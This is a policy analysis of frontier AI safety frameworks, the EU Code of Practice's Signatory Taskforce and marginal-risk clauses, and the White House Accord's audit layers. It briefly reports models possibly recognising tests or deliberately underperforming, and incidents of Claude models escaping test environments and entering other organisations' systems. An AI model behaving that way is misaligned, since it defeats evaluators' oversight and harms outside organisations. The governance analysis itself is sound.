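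Google DeepMind (2025) similarly describes early-warning tests followed by a holistic assessment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers external testing and the possibility that the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed on them. The report's length, 217 pages, doesn't guarantee that an outsider can follow the judgement. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in his newsletter review, *Gemini 4 Argon*, that he often found scores with no way to tell what they meant.

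When a company treats a threshold as crossed whenever it is unsure, the threshold becomes stricter in practice than on paper. But the company also judges how unsure it is, so one that wanted to avoid the safeguards could declare itself confident, and few outsiders would have the evidence to dispute that.

Crossing the lower threshold triggers broadly similar measures across developers. Anthropic promises to keep or improve what it calls ASL-3 protections, which include software that screens for dangerous requests and answers, controls on which users get exemptions, rewards for people who find ways round the filters, and security for the model's weights. OpenAI will not release a model that crosses the threshold until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it requires security controls during development. In version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind raised its security standard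 for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis.

The companies' duties differ at the upper threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even for models it does not plan to release. Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to give policymakers recommendations for detecting the threat early. It also recommends measures for the whole industry, including safeguards that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to break reliably, but says it cannot commit to meeting those recommendations alone. Anthropic's policy therefore has two standards for adequate protection, and the company has committed only to the less demanding one.

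Company insiders make the final decision in all three cases. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The officer's listed duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so this person officially interprets the company's own promises. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership decides and a board committee oversees the process. At Google DeepMind, a corporate governance body must approve a safety case before general release, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a third-party summary by ConductAtlas.

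Anthropic requires outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a reader would need to judge the company's conclusions. It ties the term "highly capable" to its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's directors, can also ask for a review. The reviewers may publish their disagreement, but they can't stop a release.

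### How a common vocabulary formed

METR found nine elements that recur across the 12 frameworks. All 12 companies describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way to update the document. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine say when they would halt a release, and nine say when or how often they will run tests. Eight say when they would halt development. Only seven include a plan to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Without that step, a model can score below a threshold because the testers did not try hard enough.

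No regulator told the companies to adopt this structure. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. That account favors Anthropic, but the other companies' documents partly support it. OpenAI acknowledges drawing on METR's proposal. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* links in a footnote to METR's work, to the Anthropic and OpenAI policies, and to reports by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Copying was probably also the safe choice, because AI developers, unlike the financial firms Black studied, had no practices that a regulator had already accepted.

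Shared terms make the frameworks seem more alike than they are. At OpenAI, "Critical" is the upper of two thresholds and triggers safeguards during development. Google DeepMind calls all its main thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", including the one for actors with low to medium resources. Microsoft uses "critical" for the top of a four-step scale, which a model reaches if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known weapon. OpenAI would rate the same model only High, unless it could also help an expert create a new weapon or do all the work itself. If all three companies told a minister that no model had reached a critical level, each would be making a different claim.

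Legislators then adopted the companies' terms. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, and allows these thresholds to have several tiers. The Code of Practice goes further and asks for measurable tiers defined by what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. Both leave the content of the tiers largely to the developer, so the law requires the companies' method without choosing among their interpretations of it.

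The law also influences how companies define their terms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adopts SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* instead uses "catastrophic risk" in what the company calls its plain meaning, with existential threats among the examples, and Anthropic addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents. The phrase can therefore have different meanings in Anthropic's best-known safety document and in the documents it prepares for California.

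### Checking companies against their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether each of the 16 signatories had kept the eight promises of 2023. They found that the text gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so they divided it into 30 yes-or-no indicators that followed its wording. For example, they split the promise to prioritize research on societal risks into four questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

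For each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, the researchers looked for documents the company had published by the end of 2024. They also used an AI search service to find more and checked each result by hand. A company scored one if the documents showed that it had met the indicator, and zero if they did not or if no documents turned up. When scorers disagreed, the team wrote more specific criteria, so in effect it had to interpret the commitments itself before it could measure whether companies had met them.

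OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%. The top six were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which were the only members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time. Each scored at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies, including Meta, Nvidia and IBM, scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure more directly than conduct. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to reveal how it protects its model weights, so a zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it did not disclose what it did. High scores may be too generous, because the researchers used no press reports, leaks or outside analysis, and a company may overstate how much it empowers its safety team. The scores also cannot show whether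 companies would have done the same without the commitments. Some low scores reflect a poor fit between commitment and company, since several signatories largely did not develop models. Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off date.

When the White House announced the second group of companies in September 2023, it changed the scope of the commitments by comparing models with the most advanced one the signing company had already produced, instead of with the industry's frontier. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that they have been fulfilled, fit the kind of company making them, and require a public report after a set period, such as six months.

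By METR's count, 20 companies had joined the Seoul commitments by December 2025, and 12 had published the promised safety framework, which was due before the French summit of February 2025. Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu.ai, all original signatories, are not among the 12. The published frameworks don't all meet the commitments. METR found no conditions for halting development or deployment in Cohere's framework, although the Seoul signatories had promised to halt if they could not control a model's risks. METR recorded whether each framework contained an element, not whether the company had acted on it, so its count is a generous measure of compliance.

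### How the author can change the text

All 12 frameworks in METR's comparison allow for updates, and companies do update them. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log the changes, but it doesn't have to consult anyone outside the company or give advance notice.

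Developers sometimes change a policy after failing to follow it. In an October 2024 entry in its policy history, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit. It had also replaced the test tasks named in the policy without updating the policy, and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The new version doubled the interval to six months and removed the ambiguity about the tasks. Anthropic said it lengthened the interval because frequent deadlines had forced its teams to rush tests, which is plausible. But a regulator that found a firm in breach would be unlikely to let it respond by loosening its own deadline. The public knows of these lapses only because Anthropic disclosed them.

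Other changes narrow what a safeguard has to withstand. In May 2025, the month it first applied its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level comes from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, which is more likely through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft. That may be right, but Anthropic relaxed the standard just before announcing that it had met it.

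A new danger can also prompt a developer to rewrite its safety framework. By August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model might have reached its Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would change the *Preparedness Framework* to bring its new safeguards together across training and release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already in progress. OpenAI had also slowed some of its training and tightened its monitoring, so the revision did not simply relax its rules. But the company was redefining adequate protection while it dealt with the first model that might need the highest level of protection.

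### Anthropic's pause commitment

The most far-reaching rewrite came on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment, whatever its competitors did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with plans that Anthropic expects to carry out alone and recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone.

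Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous, as they had for biology, so crossing one did not produce the clear public evidence that might have persuaded governments and competitors to act. Second, governments had moved slowly, and policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, some safeguards for the most dangerous models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, whose highest standard for protecting model weights, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible". The company could have defined its higher levels to make compliance easy, but it thought this would betray the policy's intent.

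These reasons rest on an argument about collective action. The danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful company loses the chance to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

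The remaining pause commitment depends on competitors. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic worried about the case in between, where several companies are close and some lack strong safeguards. It has no duty to delay in that case, though it says it would still "strongly consider" pausing. The board and the Trust must approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on the risks other companies' models already pose.

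In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments" and from the impression that Anthropic had irrevocably bound itself. He replied that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. On this view, people had read the old text as firmer than it was.

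The reply is accurate, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A commitment to pause matters most when a developer has strong reasons not to pause, which is likely to be when a competitor is close behind. Every developer can also make Anthropic's argument about careless rivals, and if they all accept it, none will pause. Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing staff to develop stronger safeguards, because the company treated them as a requirement for launching models. Goals that it describes as "not hard commitments" may motivate staff less.

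On the other hand, if Anthropic no longer believed it would pause alone, keeping the promise in print would have misled the public and any government relying on it. The revised policy at least makes the gap visible by requiring Anthropic to publish regular reports on the remaining risk and say whether it thinks it is meeting its own recommendations for the industry. Which consideration matters more depends largely on whether one company's pause would have persuaded others to slow down, which nobody has tested.

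Anthropic could make the change without asking a regulator, since the policy is voluntary and the company addresses its legal duties in other documents. OpenAI similarly separates its *Preparedness Framework* from its *Frontier Governance Framework*. This separation lets a company promise more than the law requires, but the company can also withdraw the extra promise without changing the text it wrote for the regulator.

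## How the EU's code is interpreted in meetings between the AI Office and developers

Developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice can rewrite their safety frameworks, but they must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework, and of every update, within five business days of confirming it. Each update also needs a changelog that gives reasons for the changes. Officials can therefore see how a company interprets the Code soon after it settles on an interpretation. Since 2026, officials have also met the signatories as a group to discuss what the Code requires. Outsiders learn about those meetings mainly from short summaries.

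### From the Act to one company's document

The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", the large-scale harms that such models could cause. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found it unclear what this involves in practice. To supply the detail, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) divides the duty into commitments, each made up of numbered measures.

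Suppose a company worries that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The Act requires it to assess and mitigate that risk. Commitment 4 of the chapter lets it go ahead with the model only if it has determined that the risk is "acceptable". Measure 4.1 bases that decision on the company's own measurable capability tiers, plus a safety margin in case its tests missed something or users get around its safeguards.

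OpenAI responded with numbered tiers in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Tier 2, for example, depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help. In July 2026, shortly before the AI Office gained the power to issue fines, OpenAI publicly outlined how its safety work matches the Code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026).

Each step is more specific than the one before, but someone still has to decide what counts as meaningful help. The chapter mostly specifies what a company must write down and justify, and leaves the company to propose how much risk is too much. Even its example of a numerical risk estimate uses placeholders, "X-Y%" likelihood by "X-Y EUR damage".

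Before releasing a model, the company must send the AI Office a Model Report that explains why it judges the risks acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and officials can ask for more. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments also judge their own risks, but they don't have to show anyone the evidence.

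The chapter's recitals, or introductory clauses, explain how to interpret it. Signatories accept that they should read every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk, because AI changes too fast for a narrow reading to stay useful. They also accept that they should read the chapter "in conjunction and in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act". A company lawyer who relies on the literal wording therefore has a weaker argument, and the AI Office can change what a measure requires in practice by issuing guidance.

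Outside groups also interpret the code. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a hypothetical developer might write, drawing mainly on the code's safety and security chapter. It gives companies a sensible starting point, but no official has promised to accept a framework copied from it.

### How the experts wrote the chapter

According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office recruited independent experts to chair the drafting, which involved nearly 1,000 stakeholders along with representatives of member states and international observers. Three of the experts' four working groups wrote the safety chapter. Their chairs were Matthias Samwald, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. One vice-chair, Markus Anderljung, had co-written the 2024 paper that recommended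 starting with principles and adding rules later.

The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), but the experts took until 10 July. They first published three drafts and asked for written comments on each. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs warned that unchanged wording was not necessarily final, because "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet". In the opening statement of the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they gave participants until 30 March to respond. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, counted 40 measures in the fourth and final version, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

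The code's entry on manipulation changed considerably between drafts. The first draft listed "persuasion and manipulation" as a systemic risk, which included large-scale disinformation, and gave election interference and loss of trust in the media as examples. By the third draft the entry was called "harmful manipulation" and applied when a model distorted people's decisions in a way likely to cause significant harm on a large scale. The final text covers the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. A chatbot that accidentally repeats false claims to millions of people fits the first version much better than the final one. The wording mattered to companies because they would have to build measurable tiers for whatever the entry covered.

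Other participants wanted a broader list. In its *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024), ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, asked the experts to add job displacement, environmental impact, unfair competition and providers that become "too big to fail". It also wanted a method for forecasting risks amid geopolitical, economic and social uncertainty. The final chapter requires forecasts, but only of when a company's own models will reach the next risk tier. None of ALLAI's proposed risks is among the four that every signatory must assess, although signatories must also look for other risks.

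Many participants also objected to the process. Providers of general-purpose models attended separate workshops with the chairs. In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued that this gave large technology companies a structural advantage over civil society, publishers and small businesses. The arrangement has some basis in the AI Act, which gives providers the larger role. Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite them to take part in drawing up codes, whereas civil society and academics "may support the process". There was also a practical reason for the arrangement, since a voluntary code would have achieved little if no major developer signed it.

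The code's text doesn't show clearly how much companies influenced it. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compared the third draft's safety measures with companies' public documents and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most measures. Perhaps the companies steered the experts who drafted the code towards existing practices, or perhaps the experts deliberately began with practices that had proved feasible. But the final version of the safety chapter contains duties that companies had reason to resist. Signatories must, for example, give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the version of a model with the fewest safety mitigations, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. They also can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than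 30 business days. To tell how much the companies influenced the code, someone would have to compare what providers requested in the workshops with the changes in the next draft.

In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints but still considered the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. They wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to manage systemic risks, and they urged the Commission to keep the scope that narrow.

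### Meta, xAI and the value of a signature

Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out, that it would not sign it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the scope of the AI Act. Both criticisms have some basis. The safety chapter repeatedly uses vague words such as "appropriate" and "adequate", and it asks developers to forecast when their models will reach a new risk tier, which the Act does not require. But the Act is vaguer than the Code, so a company that refuses to sign has to work out what the Act requires with less guidance.

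xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter, said that the safety part of the Code was worthwhile but that other parts harmed innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an over-reach. Its choice of chapters matters legally. A company that opts out of a chapter loses the easier route to showing compliance on that subject, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. xAI therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

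The Commission has promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code, which should make its decisions easier to predict. The French law firm UGGC Avocats, in *AI Act*, described this benefit as a presumption of compliance and reported that companies outside the Code could expect stricter checks. However, the objectives of the safety chapter state that following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. A signatory can therefore follow every measure as it understands them and still lose a dispute with the AI Office over what one of them means.

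### What the Signatory Taskforce can do

Signatories can raise such arguments early, through the Signatory Taskforce. Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that the AI Office announced the taskforce on 2 February 2026, six months before the Office could start to impose fines. The signatories formally set it up, and the AI Office chairs it. The European Commission says its purpose is "to facilitate a coherent application of the Code". A handbook called the Vademecum contains its rules of procedure and list of members.

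The Taskforce's purpose gives it no authority to rewrite the Code or to excuse a breach of the Act. Companies can rely on the Code because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, judged it adequate, and the signatories can't make that judgement themselves. An agreement in the Taskforce can't guarantee that a company will avoid a fine, because the Commission and the Court of Justice decide on fines.

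The Taskforce can still have a good deal of influence. The Commission expects to review the Code at least every two years, but capabilities can change a great deal between reviews, so the chairs had asked the AI Office to issue guidance continually. If officials tell the Taskforce how they understand a measure, companies have a strong incentive to adjust at once. Over time, the members could become what Black calls an interpretive community.

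### The 27 March meeting on forecasts and manipulation

On 27 March 2026 the Taskforce discussed shared forecasts of when models will reach new risk tiers, and risk scenarios for harmful manipulation. The Code leaves a lot unspecified on both subjects.

Under Measure 1.1, a company's framework must estimate when the company "reasonably" foresees having a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. But the measure doesn't specify how likely exceeding that tier must be before a company reasonably foresees it. A developer that saw a 20% chance of reaching the next tier by spring and a 70% chance by the end of the year could defend either date, and the choice affects how soon it would need stronger safeguards.

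The Code lets companies use forecasts they produce together. A joint forecast would make it harder for one company to name a conveniently late date, because the AI Office could ask why its estimate differed from everyone else's. Joint forecasts would also help smaller signatories that lack the resources to forecast well alone.

A joint forecast of when models will become "critical" would mean little while the companies don't share a set of tiers. Microsoft, for example, applies that word to abilities that OpenAI would call High. The signatories would first have to agree on a description of the ability, such as reliably guiding a novice through each stage of making a known biological weapon. Competitors also risk breaching competition law if they exchange detailed product plans. Each company could instead send its estimate privately to the AI Office, which would circulate only the combined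 result. Under the Code, officials already treat information about future plans as confidential and subject to change, so a company need not worry that an honest mistake will be mistaken for a broken promise.

A shared forecast could also lead everyone to make the same mistake. The AI Office would need its own view to notice this, but in July 2025 the chairs warned that it was "nobody's job" there to study trends at the frontier of AI. They recommended creating a foresight unit. Without one, officials assessing a joint forecast would depend largely on the companies that made it.

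Manipulation raises a different difficulty. Measure 2.2 calls for "appropriate" risk scenarios, including an appropriate number and level of detail. A biological weapons scenario has a fairly clear general shape, with an attacker, a weapon, the steps to make it and the people it could harm. Manipulation has no such standard shape. A political campaign might use a model to write a different misleading message for each voter, or a model might steer a minister towards a decision over months of apparently helpful advice, without any human planning it. These scenarios call for different tests, because the campaign needs a persuasive model that follows its instructions, while the advisory model would have to manipulate without being told to. Ordinary persuasion is also legal and often useful, so a scenario has to identify what makes the influence harmful.

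Measure 4.1 lets companies use another kind of criterion for some risks if tiers don't suit, but not for the four risks that the chapter singles out, which include harmful manipulation. OpenAI's exploratory approach to manipulation may be scientifically reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the requirement for measurable tiers based on capabilities. The AI Office will have to accept rough tiers, help companies develop better ones, or find some signatories in breach.

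### Monitoring models after release

The Taskforce met for the fourth time on 17 July 2026, about two weeks before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. Officials explained how companies could study the way people use a model after release and use the results when assessing systemic risk, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, a summary from a civil-society project on digital policy. These results would supplement the tests that companies run before release.

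Measure 3.5 requires "appropriate" monitoring and lists eleven example methods, including user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, searches of public forums and logging that protects users' privacy. Signatories must take the list into account but need not use every method on it. One company could therefore read a sample of complaints each month while another analysed patterns across all its traffic, and both could call their monitoring appropriate.

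The AI Office showed that it finds usage analysis useful by presenting it as a contribution to risk assessment. This added a view about what kind of evidence counts, but the Office apparently presented the analysis as optional. The Code has required monitoring after release since its publication, so a company that tested only once never met the Commission's expectations. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a report in the German trade press, went further than the AI Office and treated this as a change, concluding that such a company no longer meets those expectations.

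The summaries don't specify a minimum amount of data, a schedule for reviewing it or a level of misuse that would require a developer to reassess a model. Privacy also limits how closely a developer can examine conversations. When a developer releases a model's weights for download, it can't observe the copies people run, so it has to rely on public forums, incident reports and outside research.

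### Relaxing safeguards when a competitor goes first

The July meeting also covered marginal-risk clauses, which let a developer relax its safeguards if a competitor has already released a comparably risky model. The reasoning is that if anyone can get the same dangerous help elsewhere, strict safeguards on one more model prevent little additional harm.

The companies have worded the idea differently. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable protections. OpenAI must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Anthropic's October 2024 policy let it lower its required safeguards in a similar situation, on the grounds that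 its own contribution to the risk would be small. In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Its current policy requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any decision that relies heavily on the risks other companies' models already pose. Google DeepMind has written more generally that whether it adopts its own protocols may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones.

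OpenAI's version has the most safeguards against abuse, but the company decides whether it has met the conditions. It doesn't have to ask the competitor or a regulator whether the rival model lacks safeguards. If the competitor has almost none, OpenAI could also weaken its own safeguards a great deal and still claim that they are stronger.

The AI Office told the Taskforce that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. It didn't declare the clauses incompatible with the Code, so a company can keep one in its framework. According to Digital Magazin, the AI Office attached strict conditions on evidence and procedure. The magazine says a company would have to name the competing model and record which checks it still carried out, and that officials could reject its case. These details don't appear in CADE's two summaries, so they may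 be the magazine's own inference.

Several provisions of the Code support the strict reading. Under Measure 4.2, signatories may proceed only if the systemic risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. They must define their tiers by what the model can do, which a competitor's release doesn't change. The recitals also endorse the precautionary principle where scientific data can't yet support a complete assessment.

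A company could answer that the phrase "stemming from the model" supports its side. If criminals already have an equally helpful model, the harm that stems from a second one is only the extra harm it makes possible. Measure 3.1 also suggests that companies study the capabilities of other models on the market. Commitment 6 is based on similar reasoning: it exempts a model from the security requirements if it is less capable than a model that anyone can download, since protecting its weights would achieve little when thieves could download something better.

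The Code also lets a signatory skip some requirements, such as giving outside evaluators the access described in Measure 3.5, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. Siméon Campos of SaferAI called this notion "pretty broad ranging" in a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*. The provision may look like a marginal-risk clause, but the reference model has to meet the Code's criteria for a safe one. Under a marginal-risk clause, the company compares its model with one it considers unsafe, so the worse the competitor behaves, the more the company may relax its own standards.

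The main argument for marginal-risk clauses is competition. If a careful company blocks legitimate biology questions and a careless one answers everything, researchers may move to the careless company. The dangerous model is then still available and has more users, while the careful company has less money and influence. As with Anthropic's pause commitment, publishing the conditions is also more honest than making a promise the company may not keep.

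The objection to Anthropic's argument about careless rivals applies here too, because every company can use the same reasoning at once. Suppose five developers all release models that give equally dangerous help. Withdrawing any one model would change little, because an attacker could switch to another. Each developer can therefore truthfully describe its marginal risk as close to zero, although the total risk is far higher than any of them would have accepted alone. The marginal risk may not even be near zero, since each new model gives attackers another system to try when the first refuses, and keeps the help available if the first company fixes its safeguards.

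This is a strong case for leaving the decision to a regulator, and Europe has one. A company that invokes the clause is alleging that a competitor has put an inadequately protected model on the market. If the model is available in the EU, the AI Office can investigate the competitor and order it to correct the problem, which removes the reason for anyone else to lower their standards. A company that wants to relax its safeguards should first have to hand over its evidence against the competitor. The remedy is weaker if the competitor stays out of the EU. It is also weaker if the competitor has published the model's weights, because no order can recall the copies. "Exceptional circumstances" would make most sense if it referred to these cases, where the AI Office can't deal with the original danger.

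So far the AI Office has answered one vague phrase with another. Developers often release models of similar strength within months of each other, so a rival's release can't be exceptional in itself. The AI Office has apparently not published a method for deciding whether a competing model is less safe or just marketed differently, a problem that Digital Magazin also raised. It is also unclear how binding the AI Office's statement is. If remarks at a Taskforce meeting count as "AI Office guidance on the AI Act", the recitals require signatories to read the Code in accordance with them. Otherwise, a company could treat them as advice and defend its own clause in court.

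### What outsiders can learn

Digital Magazin reports that the AI Office published its account of the July meeting on 3 August, more than two weeks after the companies had heard its views in person. Reports based on that account disagree on what a marginal-risk clause lets a company do. CADE's first summary refers to companies "advancing model capabilities" in response to competitors. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* refers to a provider changing its safety approach. Digital Magazin describes permission to release a riskier model. A company trying to follow the AI Office's view would want to know whether it meant racing to build a stronger model or weakening the filters on an existing one.

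The summaries also omit which companies' clauses participants discussed, who defended them and what reasons the AI Office gave. Outsiders can learn the official position, but they can't tell whether it is a compromise or whether any company rejected it. The AI Office does not appear to have published an account of a fifth meeting by early December 2026, although the July meeting ended with a discussion of how to organise future ones. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, five weeks after the July meeting.

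Meta and the best-known Chinese developers are not signatories. Their absence matters most for marginal-risk clauses, because a signatory is quite likely to cite one of their models as its reason for relaxing safeguards, and they can't respond in the Taskforce that the model is safer than the signatory claims. If the chairs' estimate of 5 to 15 covered providers is about right, most of the 21 companies on the Commission's list of full signatories are currently too small to have systemic-risk duties.

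Researchers and civil-society groups have separate channels. The AI Act Scientific Panel, made up of independent experts appointed in June 2026, advises the AI Office on enforcement and can alert it to systemic risks. By its 23 November meeting, the panel had contributed questions about loss of control that the AI Office put to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It was also planning work on manipulation and evaluations, subjects close to those the Taskforce discussed in March.

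The Advisory Forum gives businesses and civil society a more general role. At its second meeting, on 16 November, members elected one co-chair for commercial interests and one for non-commercial interests, heard about the AI Office's enforcement work, and discussed AI companions and AI agents. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* mentions no discussion of marginal-risk clauses or shared forecasts. Members could raise those subjects in future, but the companies and the AI Office would already have discussed how to interpret them without the Forum.

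The Commission has also published a longer interpretation outside the Taskforce. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026), published on 28 October, examines how to interpret Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, where the need for clarity is greatest. This measure requires companies to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work.

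The report analyses the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of each provision. It also applies the principle of proportionality and the EU principle that laws should be read in a way that gives them practical effect. It then compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities and a detailed checklist. Companies, campaigners and non-signatories who disagree can point to the step they think is wrong. But a checklist may encourage companies to tick boxes, as Black's compliance paradox would predict. Responsibility for risk is also an easier subject than acceptable risk, because other industries have decades of experience with it. The AI Office would have far less precedent to draw on if it tried to explain "exceptional circumstances" in the same way.

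## How auditors and minimum standards give content to the White House Accord

The National Law Review points out that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, carries no penalties and gives no federal agency the job of checking compliance. The AI Office can tell developers how it reads a vague phrase in the EU's Code, but the Accord's signatories have no supervisor to ask. The companies, the auditors they hire and possibly the courts will have to work out what the Accord requires.

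### Four layers and their undefined words

The Accord is 308 words long, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a blog post critical of it. Most of the Accord describes four "layers of controls and audits" for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the wording of each layer.

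| Layer | What each company should do | Words without a definition |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they do not hack other systems | "robust", "alignment", "unintended ways" |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | "as intended", "issues" |
| Outside assessor | Have an outsider assess whether the controls work | "independent", "auditor or evaluator", "as intended" |
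| Board committee | Oversee the other layers and receive their reports | "independent", "oversee" |

The word "robust" does not give an auditor anything to measure. Controls that reliably stop a careless employee might fail against a model that is trying to get around them. Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, noted that the signatories defined neither "robust" nor "alignment" and proposed no way to measure them, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.

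"Unintended ways" is easier to interpret because everyone involved knows what prompted it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* traces the phrase to incidents at three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed test incidents of their own. The phrase clearly covers a model that escapes a test environment and breaks into another organisation's network. But testers often tell a model to attack a simulated target, and the model might attack a real company, mistaking it for part of the exercise. The developer could then say that the model followed its instructions and that the test was at fault.

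The phrase "as intended" could weaken the audits the most, because the company decides what it intended. Suppose a company's software reviews one in every thousand sessions of its AI agents, and staff read the alerts on Mondays. An auditor who confirms both facts could report that the monitoring operated as intended, even if an agent spent all of Tuesday inside another organization's servers. Financial auditors ask separately whether a control would catch the problem if everyone followed it and whether people did follow it. The Accord clearly covers the second question but may not cover the first. Its wording also lets a stricter auditor argue that a control that can't stop models from hacking is not operating as intended, because the controls exist for that purpose.

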